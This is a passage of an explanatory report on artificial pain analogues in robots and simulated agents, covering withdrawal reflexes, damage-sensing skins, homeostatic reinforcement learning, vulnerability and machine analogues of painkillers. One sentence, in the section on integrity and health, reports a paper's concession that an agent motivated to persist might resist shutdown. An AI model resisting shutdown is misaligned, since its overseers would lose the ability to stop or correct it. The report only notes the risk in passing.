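Babayeva and colleagues call their subject artificial nociception and distinguish it from subjective pain, although their equations still include a "pain gain". They covered a six-jointed industrial arm with ten pressure-sensitive pads, each of which sends a single pressure value about 25 times a second.

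The pain gain sets the strength of the withdrawal on a scale from 0 to 1. It stays at 0 until the pressure in a pad rises by 6 hectopascals, about 0.6% of atmospheric pressure, then climbs to 0.35 at 12 hectopascals and 1 at 20. The 0.35 comes from an experiment on human reflexes, in which people bent the elbow by about 2.3° when a stimulus was three times their pain threshold and by about 6.5° when it was four times. Babayeva and colleagues chose the pressures by trial on their own robot rather than from human data. Pressing a pad with one finger can trigger the reflex, so the thresholds do not mark the point at which the arm would be damaged.

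They compared three withdrawal reflexes. The uniform reflex turns four joints by fixed angles to fold the arm towards its base, wherever and however hard someone touches it. The location-dependent reflex imitates human withdrawal. A touch near the robot's "wrist" mainly bends the wrist and elbow, a touch on the "upper arm" mainly moves the shoulder, and a harder touch produces a larger movement. The Cartesian reflex moves the touched pad directly away from the contact for half a second, without imitating human movement.

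Fifteen people, nine of whom had never used a robot arm, tried all three reflexes in a game. As the arm traced a figure of eight, they touched whichever pad turned red, at least ten times for each reflex. They rated the robot on the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of scales for how humanlike, animate, likeable and safe a robot seems, and answered eight further questions. They then chose between the reflexes directly.

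The uniform reflex, meant as a baseline, did best, and the reflex modelled on human biology led on no measure. The uniform reflex scored significantly higher than the Cartesian reflex for human likeness, animacy and likeability, and higher than the location-dependent reflex for human likeness. It also received seven more votes than the runner-up for feeling safest, though the questionnaire's safety ratings hardly differed. It led by only one or two votes for "most natural" and "most human-like", as did the Cartesian reflex for "most appropriate", and such margins mean little with 15 participants.

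Babayeva and colleagues think people preferred a movement they could predict after a few touches. A reflex that looked human did not always protect the arm, because in some poses the uniform and location-dependent reflexes could push the touched pad towards the contact. The Cartesian reflex always moved it away.

Other robots only display pain. Engineers at Osaka University built Affetto, a robot child's head that can wince when its artificial skin receives an electric charge, and some medical training dummies grimace when a student presses a sore spot. A real sensor may trigger the expression, but the facial movement does not protect the robot. A working withdrawal reflex, by contrast, reduces the force on the machine whether or not anyone is watching. The dummy's grimace is meant to teach the student to press more gently, and an engineer could just as easily make it respond to a harmless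 input, such as spoken praise.

### Skins that register harm

Some engineers have moved the detection of harm into the robot's skin. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* (2020) argues that sending every touch to a central processor adds wiring and delay and makes the system less robust. It describes nodes in the skin that process nociceptive signals and trigger an arm's escape reflex. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* (2025) describes a simpler arm that senses heat. A temperature difference generates a voltage, and the motor runs only if the voltage passes a threshold.

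In December 2025 a team led by Yu Xinge published a design for a robotic skin that detects damage to itself as well as harmful pressure. According to City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025), intense or persistent pressure triggers a protective response without central processing. TechSpot explains that each sensor encodes pressure mainly in the frequency of its spikes and also sends a regular pulse to confirm that it is working. If the pulses stop, the system marks that patch as damaged or disconnected, and someone can replace the module. In tests, an arm covered with the skin recoiled from excessive pressure. A connected robot face also changed its expression, but this, like Affetto's wince, offered no protection.

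*A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor that distinguishes touch from harm by duration as well as force. One part responds within 5 milliseconds and measures where and how hard something is pressing at that moment. Another part feeds a transistor whose current builds up while pressure continues or repeats, and a current above 3.5 microamps counts as pain. On a robotic hand, a pressure of 10 kilopascals, about that of a 100-gram weight on one square centimetre, counted as harmless when it lasted 0.21 seconds but made the hand draw back when it lasted 0.49 seconds. The system then lowered its threshold, and the same pressure caused a withdrawal after only 0.06 seconds.

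This change is closer to sensitisation, which sea anemones also show, than to the conditioned reflex Qiu and colleagues compare it to, because the hand did not learn that a neutral cue predicted harm. In a separate test of the sensor, the heightened sensitivity was also brief. A light press of about 4 kilopascals produced a stronger response than normal 1.4 seconds after a hard press, but a normal one after 4 seconds. Huaping Wu, the senior author, told Öz that the device "neither feels pain nor creates pain in the user" (*Scientists Built Prosthetic 'Skin' That Mimics One Crucial Feature of Pain*, 2026).

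A pressure threshold cannot distinguish a hard but harmless push from a cut. Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, tried to separate the two with software. They laid a grid of copper wires under a sheet of silicone rubber and trained a neural network to learn normal contact from 300 recordings of one hand touching the intact skin. A momentary departure from normal raises a "pain" score, and a lasting one raises a "damage" score, but the system assesses damage only after the pain score triggers an alarm.

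Fukagawa and Matsumoto then cut and scraped the skin. The system gave no false alarms when someone pressed the skin hard without damaging it, but it was not good at recognising damage, scoring 0.653 on a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would presumably miss slow wear that never sets off the pain alarm.

Engineers have built a hand that pulls back from a needle, like the imaginary robot at the start of this report. The Polish news report *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć* (Łysoń, 2026) describes NI-skin, developed by a team from China's Southern University of Science and Technology and partner institutions. The skin has more than 10,000 sensing points and produces a new map of touch every 10 milliseconds. Getting from measurement to interpretation takes about 23 milliseconds.

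The system recognises sharp objects from the force, how concentrated it is, and how fast the pressure pattern is changing. The hand loosened its grip on a spiny chestnut and drew back from a needle before the point pierced the skin. When the researchers switched the reflex off, the hand kept moving and some of its sensors were damaged, which is good evidence that the reflex protects the skin. Łysoń points out that the demonstrations do not establish that the reflex is reliable in everyday work, where an oversensitive hand might keep stopping whenever it touched something rough.

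### Reflexes and plans

According to Fox News, the Hong Kong skin sends spikes from ordinary contact to the robot's central processor for interpretation, but when force exceeds a preset threshold, it sends a high-voltage spike straight to the motors. This direct route is a local reflex, like a person's first jerk away from a hot stove.

A damage signal can have wider effects if it reaches the system that plans the robot's actions. The planner can combine it with camera data and information about the current task, then choose another route, use the other hand or abandon the task. Biologists similarly ask whether an animal's nociceptors connect to integrative brain regions.

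A damage signal can reach a robot's central computer and still produce only a reflex. When someone touches the arm that Babayeva and colleagues built, its controller saves the current pose, interrupts the task and carries out the reflex. It then returns the arm to the saved pose and continues the task. If a shelf stood in the way, the arm would hit it, back off, return and hit it again. Babayeva and colleagues describe a more flexible controller by Vorndamme and others, which can preserve, relax or abandon the task after a collision. They also mention a model by Feng and Zeng that anticipates injury, a step towards learned avoidance.

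None of these designs makes damage matter to the rest of the machine. Once the researchers had disabled the rule that made the hand stop, nothing else stopped it, and it lost sensors to the needle. Qiu and colleagues designed their sensor mainly for the sockets of artificial legs, where prolonged pressure can give the wearer an ulcer. In a trial with three wearers, Öz reports, it correctly identified 86.4% of brief episodes of discomfort and 90.9% of prolonged ones, judged against the wearers' own ratings and those of observers. An ulcer would hurt the wearer and make walking harder. The same warning makes the robotic hand withdraw, but a torn sensor would not affect the robot's power supply or computer.

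## Vulnerability: giving a machine a condition it must maintain

Damage to one part of an animal's body can weaken the rest. An infected cut, for example, can make the animal worse at finding food or escaping danger. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio proposed building machines that similarly depend on their own condition.

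### The feeling machines proposal

Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are. A delivery robot's goals belong to the company that runs it, whereas an animal has a goal of its own, which is to stay alive. It pursues this goal through homeostasis, which keeps internal variables such as temperature and energy within the range it needs. In Damasio's theory, feelings such as hunger and pain are the mental expression of how well the animal is staying within that range.

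The proposed machines would treat certain internal variables as their "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them balanced, according to Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, where Damasio works.

The machines would also have soft bodies. A hard shell may show little strain until it cracks, but a soft skin stretches and compresses under light contact, and sensors in it can detect tears and leaks. The machine would combine these readings with those from its other senses, so it could connect the sight of a sharp edge with the state of its skin. Engineers usually try to make robots more resilient by adding armour or computing power. Man and Damasio wrote that their design instead begins by "paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", as quoted by the entertainment site Nerdist.

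Their claim about feeling is weaker than the title suggests. They predict that the machines would "exhibit equivalents to feeling" and write, more cautiously, that under certain conditions the machines might acquire a way of motivating and evaluating their behaviour "akin to that of feelings in living organisms". An internal signal could fit both descriptions by performing some of the functions of a feeling, even if the machine experienced nothing.

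SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes another, more ambitious passage, in which Man and Damasio complain that engineers do not design robots to represent their internal state in a way that would let them "experience that state in a mental space". This implies that a better design might make such experience possible. But Man and Damasio also present the machines as a platform for investigating consciousness, which suggests that they regard whether the machines would have experiences as an open question.

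Damasio still considers it possible for robots to be conscious. In Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), an interviewer asked him whether a body could make an AI vulnerable enough to be conscious. He replied that it "could develop consciousness, but not like our consciousness".

### What the patent covers

The University of Southern California owns a US patent on the idea, Damasio and Man's *Machines with feeling analogues* (2024). The application, *Design of Machines with Feeling Analogues* (2021), contains 20 claims, which are numbered statements of what the inventors want to protect. Examiners often narrow claims before granting a patent.

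The broadest claim in the application describes a machine with a soft or deformable housing, actuators such as motors, a sensor that monitors the housing, another that monitors the surroundings, and a neural network that uses data from both sensors. That claim would cover many soft robots, whether or not they regulate anything. Narrower claims add a "homeostasis level", which the network calculates from the condition of the housing and the effect of the surroundings on it. The machine can then start, stop or change a task to correct the level. One claim covers a housing that includes organic tissue.

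None of the application's 20 claims mentions feeling, and none requires that damage make the machine worse at looking after itself. In one example, a robot with intact skin stays on a route where it might hit something, while one whose skin is already torn changes course. That is sensible, but the computer inside the torn robot's housing could still be working perfectly.

Another example comes closer to vulnerability. A neural network reads handwritten digits and accepts or rejects each zero or one it recognises, as if deciding whether to eat it. Both digits raise the energy of a simulated organism, but zeros inhibit its nervous system and ones excite it. In some versions, this inhibition or excitation changes how strongly the network's own neurons respond to their inputs, so a bad choice could impair its recognition of later digits.

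### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

A machine that monitors its condition still has to learn what to do about it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward, a number defined by the designer. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to explain where an animal's rewards come from by calculating them from the state of its body. The calculation has four parts.

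1. The internal state is a set of numbers, such as the animal's temperature and blood glucose.
2. The target, or set point, is the ideal value of each number.
3. The drive, D, is a single number that measures how far the internal state is from the target. It is zero when every variable is at its ideal value.
4. The reward, r, is the amount by which an action reduces the drive. An action that increases the drive earns a negative reward.

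Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, write the reward as

r = β(D before − D after)

where β is a constant that sets the scale. In one of their simulations the only internal variable is energy, its target is 0, and the drive is the square of its distance from the target. β is 100, and a unit of food adds 0.1 to the agent's energy. Leaving aside the small amount of energy that the agent uses at each step, the same food has these effects:

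| Energy before | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 9 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

The food is worth nine times as much to a badly depleted agent as to one that is nearly full, and an agent at its target loses by eating. The ninefold difference comes from squaring the distance. If the drive were the distance itself, the food would earn 10 whether the agent's energy was −0.5 or −0.1. Keramati and Gutkin also chose a curved drive function, partly because food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.

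They proved that an agent that maximises this kind of reward also minimises its deviations from the target, provided that it discounts the future, meaning that a reward counts for less the later it comes. Suppose that each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is slightly less than 1. If the drive starts at D₀ and then takes the values D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, the total reward, leaving out β, is

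D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change its starting drive, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, losses and later gains cancel out, so only the starting and final states affect the total. An agent could then come close to starving, eat just before the end, and receive as much reward as one that had eaten regularly.

An agent of this kind can also learn to act before anything goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, shortly after a cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent that could choose between warming up and doing nothing learned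 the same response, because it kept the agent's temperature closer to normal overall.

Animals have several needs at once, which can conflict. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) describes a simulated forager that pays most attention to signals about its most urgent need. It survived about twice as well as an agent that spread the same amount of attention evenly. The researchers wrote the rule for directing attention themselves, so the result does not show that an agent would learn it.

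### When a falling number becomes vulnerability

An agent can learn to keep its energy up without being vulnerable. In the simulation with the food values above, the agent moves along a row of five positions and loses 0.003 units of energy at each step. The run ends if its energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent that started at 0 and never ate would last about 330 steps, and it would move and perceive equally well throughout, because its energy level doesn't affect what it can do until the run ends.

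Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a circular relationship in which an agent's internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". The agent on the row of five positions does not fit this definition, although they describe agents in homeostatic reinforcement learning as vulnerable in general. Another of their simulations, set in an open field, comes closer, because an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and needs a partner to bring it food. Random accidents can also put an agent in this state. But the impairment is all or nothing, and it does not affect the neural network that chooses the agent's actions.

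In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) criticised earlier researchers for labelling arbitrary values "homeostatic" and instructing a program to keep them in range. Man and colleagues instead tried to build a network whose choices would affect its own ability to think. The network classifies images of handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lower its learning rate, which controls how much it changes after each example, and digits from 5 to 9 raise it.

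At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program tests whether to "ingest" the current digit. It simulates training the network on recent images at two learning rates: the current one and the one that would result from ingesting the digit. If the network trained at the new rate classifies the images more accurately, the program adopts that rate.

The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that an image of a zero might count as a nine. With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving.

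It is doubtful that vulnerability caused the improvement. The researchers compared the homeostatic network with fixed and randomly changing learning rates, but not with a network that could test different rates and adopt the best one without ingesting anything. Testing may account for the whole benefit. In the published pseudocode, the effect of a digit also depends on the label the network predicts, not on the correct label. A misread digit therefore has the effect the network predicted, and the network cannot harm itself by mistaking one digit for another. It is still mildly vulnerable, because a poor learning rate can leave it less accurate, and it then has to evaluate the next change by simulating that less accurate version of itself.

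### Integrity, health and mortality

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which Damasio co-wrote, gives more general definitions. It starts from the idea of a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave whatever it does. The rover described earlier is in one when it is stranded with a flat battery. The table applies the paper's main terms to the rover, with "policy" meaning the agent's rule for choosing what to do.

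| Term | Definition | The rover |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the current state of its sensors, actuators and policy | It can still reach the charger |
| Health | The likelihood that the agent will keep its integrity over some period | Its chance of still being able to reach the charger in a month's time |
| Vulnerability | The extent to which changes in the sensors, actuators or policy make a terminal state more likely | How much a bent wheel raises the risk of getting stranded |
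| Mortality | The constant possibility of entering a terminal state from which the agent cannot recover | It could run flat at any time and be unable to move again |

It is hard to say whether a machine that people can repair is mortal. Christov-Moore and colleagues do not count a state as terminal if an external reset brings the agent back. But they also write that outside help might restore parts of a system in a terminal state, and that what matters is whether the agent itself can still do anything. If a rescue counts as a reset, a rover whose owner always recharges it is not mortal. Yoshida and Man's agents would not be mortal either, because the simulation resets after each death and the same neural network continues learning.

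Vulnerability is easier to build in. Christov-Moore and colleagues list many ways to do this in a simulation. One is to tie the quality of the agent's sensors to its store of energy, so that a depleted agent would see less clearly and have more trouble finding food. Another is to reduce the computation available for each decision as energy falls, which would leave the agent less able to plan its recovery.

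A designer could avoid these problems by shielding the agent's sensors and computer from the simulated world. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that this would be safer, but argue that a shielded agent cannot adapt much when its surroundings change, and that adaptability requires some risk of harmful change. They also hope that shared vulnerability would help an agent care about others, though they concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown.

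### Does predicted integrity have to be felt?

Christov-Moore and colleagues write that changes in predicted integrity "are theorized to form the basis of affect", a general term for feelings and moods. On this theory, valence is positive when an event makes the agent more likely to keep its integrity, and negative when it makes this less likely. If the agent cannot quickly resolve a negative prediction, the result is stress, a signal that it needs to revise its policy or its model of the world.

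Suppose the rover estimates a 90% chance of reaching its charger. It then hits a rock and bends a wheel, and its estimate falls to 60%, so the valence is negative. As it gets closer to the charger without further trouble, the estimate rises again and the valence becomes positive, even though the battery is still draining. The reward in homeostatic reinforcement learning would instead be negative at every step until the rover started charging.

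"Valence" here means the direction in which an estimate changes, not how an experience feels. The paper's wording does not imply that every machine with such an estimate has feelings, since something can be the basis of a feeling without being enough to produce one. Comparing some ordinary devices helps test whether a variable that plays this role has to be felt.

A thermostat measures how far the temperature is from a target and acts to reduce the difference. But it regulates the room's temperature rather than its own condition, and it works just as well when the room is cold.

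A phone with a low battery is closer, because the variable, battery charge, describes the phone itself. The phone can estimate how long its charge will last and dim its screen to save power, and it stops working if the battery runs out. However, its owner has to plug it in, so slower processing does not make recharging harder.

A robot that must find its own charger could be built to have less computing power for planning when its battery is low. If it looks 20 moves ahead on a full battery but only five on a low one, it may drive into a dead end it would otherwise have avoided. Getting out wastes power, which leaves even less computing power for planning the rest of the route. This robot is vulnerable under both definitions. If it also tracks its chances of reaching the charger, it has valence in the sense Christov-Moore and colleagues propose.

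Such a robot is plausible. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* notes that robots already monitor their battery levels, motor temperature and wear, and describes a plan to let these readings influence learning and decisions instead of only triggering fixed responses.

Few people think that a thermostat or a phone feels anything, and although the robot is more complicated, nothing in its description requires it to feel anything either. When its power is low, it shortens its search, finds a worse route, and lowers its estimate of its survival. A programmer could give a video game character the same loop, with an energy score, a rule that shortens its planning as the score falls, and a running estimate of its survival. Anyone who thinks the robot's estimate must be felt has to accept that the game character's is felt too, or explain what else feeling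 requires.

Damasio thinks that more than self-regulation is needed. He told Nautilus that bacteria regulate themselves without having a self or knowing what they are doing. Closer to Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* explains that, in his theory, feelings belong to complex organisms with nervous systems and continuously represent how close the body is to its ideal state. The robot's estimate is also a continuously updated representation of its condition. It might count as a feeling if any representation with that content is enough, but not if the representation must come from a nervous system in a living body.

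Human cases also count against a simple link between predicted integrity and feeling. Chronic high blood pressure raises the risk of early death, but most people who have it cannot feel it. Phantom limb pain can be severe even when the person is in no danger. Supporters of the theory can reply that only the brain's own predictions matter, and that the brain may miss the danger from high blood pressure and wrongly predict harm to a missing limb. This is possible, but the reply makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can measure those predictions separately from the feelings they are supposed to explain.

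An agent can protect itself without such a variable. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe simulated agents that receive no reward for surviving and only try to keep open the greatest variety of future actions and states. Because death would end that variety, they head straight for food when their energy is low and explore more freely when it is not, behavior that an observer might easily take for hunger.

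The theory still has some appeal because it would explain why feelings are good or bad, why they concern the individual who has them, and why they motivate action. Functionalists, who think that a mental state is defined by what it does, could conclude that a machine has a feeling if one of its internal states plays the whole role that the feeling plays in people. But pain in people also draws attention, affects what they remember and competes with their other needs. A machine's estimate of its own integrity has none of these effects unless a designer connects it to the rest of the machine.

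## Memory of injury, trade-offs and pain relief in machines

A reflex can pull a robot's hand off a needle, but it can't make the robot avoid the workbench where it was pricked when it returns the next day. To identify pain in animals, biologists look for longer-lasting effects: learning what predicts harm, protecting an injury, weighing harm against other needs, and seeking relief. Researchers have built simple versions of the first three in machines, mostly in simulation. These models also help show what pain relief would mean for a robot.

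### Learning to avoid a cue

*A brain-inspired robot pain model based on a spiking neural network* (Feng and Zeng, 2022) describes an experiment with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot first moves its left arm at random with the elbow straight, and learns where its hand should appear in the camera image for each set of joint angles. It then predicts the position of its hand every 100 milliseconds. If the hand is somewhere else, artificial "error" neurons fire and activate a group of "pain" neurons, and the robot says "OUCH!".

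Feng and Zeng staged the injuries to avoid damaging the robot. In one test, they bent its elbow with a black object. The program ignored the elbow's sensor, so the rest of the system registered the bend as a broken arm. In the other test, the object hit the arm and the program stopped all movement to simulate motor failure.

The black object was in view of the robot's camera during each staged injury, and neurons representing the object fired close in time to the pain neurons. The learning rule strengthens the connection between two neurons when one fires just before the other. Afterward, the sight of the object alone set off the pain neurons, and the robot moved to avoid it.

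The robot learned only the link between the object and the alarm. Feng and Zeng programmed the avoidance movement, and they point out that an animal would learn it by trial and error. The alarm also responds to surprise, not damage. Gently bending the robot's elbow would set it off, but a needle that pierced the hand without moving it would not.

### Remembering what work costs

Wear is harder to learn from than a blow, because it builds up over years and no single event reveals it. An agent can find out how fast its body wears only by wearing it out. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, proposes that such an agent would need a signal, a memory and a rule for choosing work to protect itself.

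The signal depends on load. Leaving out random noise and differences between individuals, its strength for each activity is

signal = load of the activity × sensitivity

where sensitivity rises as the body wears. The same job therefore produces a stronger signal in a worn body, and the signal stops when the agent stops doing the job.

For each kind of work, the memory stores the payoff, y, and the signal the work produced, c, which Maass calls its felt cost. The agent updates these numbers only for work it has just done. It assumes that work it has never tried has a felt cost of zero.

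In each period the agent decides what share of its time, a, to give to each kind of work. It maximises its expected pay

a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + a₃y₃ + …

while keeping the total felt cost under a ceiling, τ:

a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + … ≤ τ

A simple example shows why the memory matters. Suppose a worker has to choose one job each year and the ceiling is 0.38. Laying floors pays best and has a felt cost of 0.6. Laying carpet pays a little less and has a felt cost of 0.5. Lighter work pays least and has a felt cost of 0.1. The worker knows what each job pays but has to discover its felt cost.

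| Year | Remembers nothing | Remembers only last year | Remembers every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floors | Floors | Floors |
| 2 | Floors | Carpet | Carpet |
| 3 | Floors | Floors | Lighter work |
| 4 | Floors | Carpet | Lighter work |

A worker who remembers nothing never has a reason to change jobs, because they have forgotten any pain by the time they next choose. A worker who remembers only last year leaves floors for carpet, which is the best-paid job whose pain they don't know, though not the gentlest. By the time carpet proves too painful, they have forgotten how much laying floors hurt. Only the third worker reaches the lighter work and stays there.

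Maass simulated 2,000 floor layers' knees and based the rates of wear on published measurements of cartilage loss. Each knee went through a working life from age 16 to at most 65 under several policies.

| Policy | Average age when the work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, remembering only the latest period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal and lasting memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
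| Sparing the knee from the first day, no signal | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The signal and lasting memory together added 4.4 working years on average. Of the 2,000 bodies, 69.3% gained working years and none lost any, although 23.1% produced less over their careers. Without lasting memory, the signal added only about one year, and the agent went back to heavy work 6.6 times in a working life. In a separate run, agents that did not remember even the latest period gained nothing.

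The last row of the table shows that an agent without any signal can protect its knee for longer if it already knows which work is gentle. Maass does not treat this as a fair comparison, because a new floor layer would not know which work is gentle. However, a robot's manufacturer might know. The benefit of the signal and memory also depends on the workplace. When Maass added a rule that limited kneeling for everyone, agents with the signal and memory worked about a year less on average than those without, and 43.6% of bodies lost working time.

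Memory can even be a disadvantage. Maass also simulated a robot that lifts patients and has to retire when it can no longer pass certification. It lasted 51 months without a damage signal, 323 months with one, and 289 months with both the signal and memory. This robot can calculate the strain of every activity from its motor signals, including activities it has never tried, so it does not need memory to find the gentlest one. Memory made it too cautious, and it spent 44% of its time on its gentlest activity, compared with 24% without memory.

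For agents trained by reinforcement learning, Maass used a memory more like an animal's fear of a place. It permanently records the strongest signal in each situation and keeps a separate safety score, which rises with uneventful exposure and fades over time. The agent's avoidance depends on the difference between the recorded signal and the safety score, and it spreads to similar situations. A robot with this memory would return to the workbench after enough harmless visits to places like it, but might avoid it again after a long absence.

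Maass uses the language of feeling throughout but states that "nothing affective is implemented". A felt cost, for example, is a stored number that limits how much of a job the agent will do.

### Weighing injury against hunger

Maass's ceiling is not quite a motivational trade-off. Once an agent has reached the ceiling, no amount of extra pay will persuade it to accept a higher felt cost. A real trade-off needs something more like a price, such as

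value = earnings − w × signal

where w is the weight that the agent gives to the damage signal. With this formula, high enough earnings can justify a strong signal. Maass proves for a simplified model that an agent takes too little care if w is too low and too much if it is too high. If the agent can divide its time freely between jobs, only one value of w gives the best result.

An agent might also need to weigh injury differently at different times. A well-fed animal can afford to rest a wounded leg, while a starving one may have to walk on it. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) describes a simulated body that learns to make this adjustment. The simulation illustrates a proposed three-step definition of valence.

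1. Measure how responsive the system is. This means finding how much each of its actions, including the firing of its neurons, would change if each of its internal parameters changed slightly. These sensitivities form a table of numbers called a Jacobian, J. Its overall size, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
2. Take the logarithm, λ = log ‖J‖. When the system is dead, nothing in it responds, so ‖J‖ is zero and λ is minus infinity.
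3. Valence is the rate at which λ changes, counting only changes that come through the system's internal signals, such as damage receptors, hunger signals and forecasts based on them.

If a hunger signal halves all the body's responses, λ falls by about 0.69. The fall is the same whether ‖J‖ drops from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.1 to 0.05, so a loss of a given size lowers λ more in a body that is already weak. Damage to brain tissue also makes a person less responsive, but not through such a signal, so on this definition the damage has no valence. This fits the fact that people can lose brain tissue without pain.

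The body Balduzzi describes has an energy reserve, tissue that can be damaged, and receptors that respond to damage. When the receptors fire, the body withdraws from the harm. A separate control, which Balduzzi calls the receptor gain, lowers activity at the injured place and, to a lesser extent, everywhere else. The reduced activity represents guarding the injury and resting.

In one experiment, Balduzzi damaged one of the body's 32 locations. With the receptors and gain both working, valence was negative, mainly at the injury. With the receptors switched off, valence was zero and the body lost more tissue, as happens to people born unable to feel pain. With only the gain switched off, the receptors still fired and the body still withdrew, but valence was again zero. Balduzzi compares this to pain asymbolia, but the comparison is loose because people with asymbolia often fail to withdraw.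 When Balduzzi activated the receptors without any injury, valence was negative although no tissue was lost, as in phantom limb pain.

Balduzzi set the gain by hand in this experiment and acknowledges that the results follow from the definitions and these choices. The results show that the definition can fit the medical cases, but they are not independent evidence that it is correct.

The later experiments are more informative because the body learned how strongly to guard and rest. It learned to do both, and it rested more when repairs used more energy, which made valence more negative. Balduzzi then made food scarce and let a hunger signal influence how much the injured body rested. In all ten simulated systems, hungrier bodies learned to rest less. The negative valence from the receptors shrank, as did the valence when receptors were activated without injury.

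The injury's total valence barely changed, however, because more of it now came through the energy signal. The hungry body also lost more tissue. It tolerated more harm to meet another need, like the bumblebees that accepted a hot feeder when the alternative was less sweet. But Balduzzi built in the connection between hunger and rest, modelling it on a circuit in mice. Learning determined only the connection's direction and strength.

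### What is measured and what is called "felt"

Balduzzi's program records the body's tissue, energy and activity, and how much each signal changes λ, but it does not measure feeling. Balduzzi calls a change in λ "felt" when it comes through an internal signal, because the hypothesis is that such changes are feelings in certain systems.

Those systems must sustain themselves, meaning they run down unless they act to prevent it, and each must be a single subject of experience. The simulated body represents a self-sustaining system, but the computer running the simulation gets its power from outside. Balduzzi says the hypothesis applies to the body being modelled, not to the simulation.

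A robot would count as self-sustaining if it had learned to recharge itself and became gradually less responsive as its charge signal fell. A robot that recharged itself but worked at full strength until its battery cut out would not count. Whether a self-sustaining robot felt anything would still depend on whether it was a subject.

The definition also does not easily explain pain that lasts. If valence is a rate of change, a constant signal has none, yet a toothache can go on for days. Balduzzi answers that strong, prolonged pain tends to intensify as the nervous system becomes more sensitive, so the signal is still changing. He accepts that pain that persisted while its signals stayed constant would be evidence against the hypothesis.

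### What an analgesic would do to a robot

A painkiller acts somewhere between an injury and the behaviour that follows, and an engineer can intervene at similar points in a machine, even one that feels nothing. But such a machine would have no suffering to relieve. Sharkey, who doubts that robots could ever feel pain, writes that it "would make no sense" to suggest giving them analgesics.

Lowering the sensor's gain would act like a local anaesthetic such as lidocaine. Less of the damage signal would reach the rest of the robot, impairing both its reflexes and its planning. With the gain at zero, the hand would not pull back from the needle.

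If the signal's weight in planning were lowered, the robot could still report which finger was injured and how badly, and a local reflex would still work, but the injury would have less influence on what it chose to do. This most resembles the experience of patients on morphine who say that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. The match is imperfect because morphine can also weaken nociception, and Balduzzi treats opioids as quieting the signal itself. Lowering both the gain and the weight would imitate morphine more closely.

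Erasing the robot's memory of the injury would not affect the injury itself. The robot would still pull its hand back and protect the finger, but it would later return to the bench. A patient who was awake and in pain during an operation still suffered, even if a drug prevents them from remembering it. The same would be true of a robot that could suffer.

Maass trained agents that lacked each of these functions, which gives some idea of what would be lost through the three interventions. Some agents were floor layers. Others controlled machines in a fleet. Each machine had a hidden weakness in one of eight kinds of work, and its owner wrote it off after three incidents.

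| Agent | Similar intervention | Floor layers who lost their trade | Machines written off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 1.8% | 17.8% |
| No damage signal | Sensor gain at zero | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| Signal has no weight | Planning weight at zero | 9.7% | 18.8% |
| No lasting memory | Memory erased | 1.2% | 53.5% |

Removing the signal was harmful in both cases. Removing the weight given to it harmed the floor layers but made no clear difference to the fleet, whose agents had another reason to avoid damage because it eventually led to them losing their work. Removing the memory was disastrous for the fleet but made no clear difference to the floor layers, who had already learned much in training about sparing the knee and could still see a summary of the signal over the past five years.

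These figures are only a rough guide to a painkiller's effects. Maass trained each agent without the function from the start, whereas a painkiller would temporarily remove it from a machine that had learned to rely on it.

### Whether a machine would seek relief

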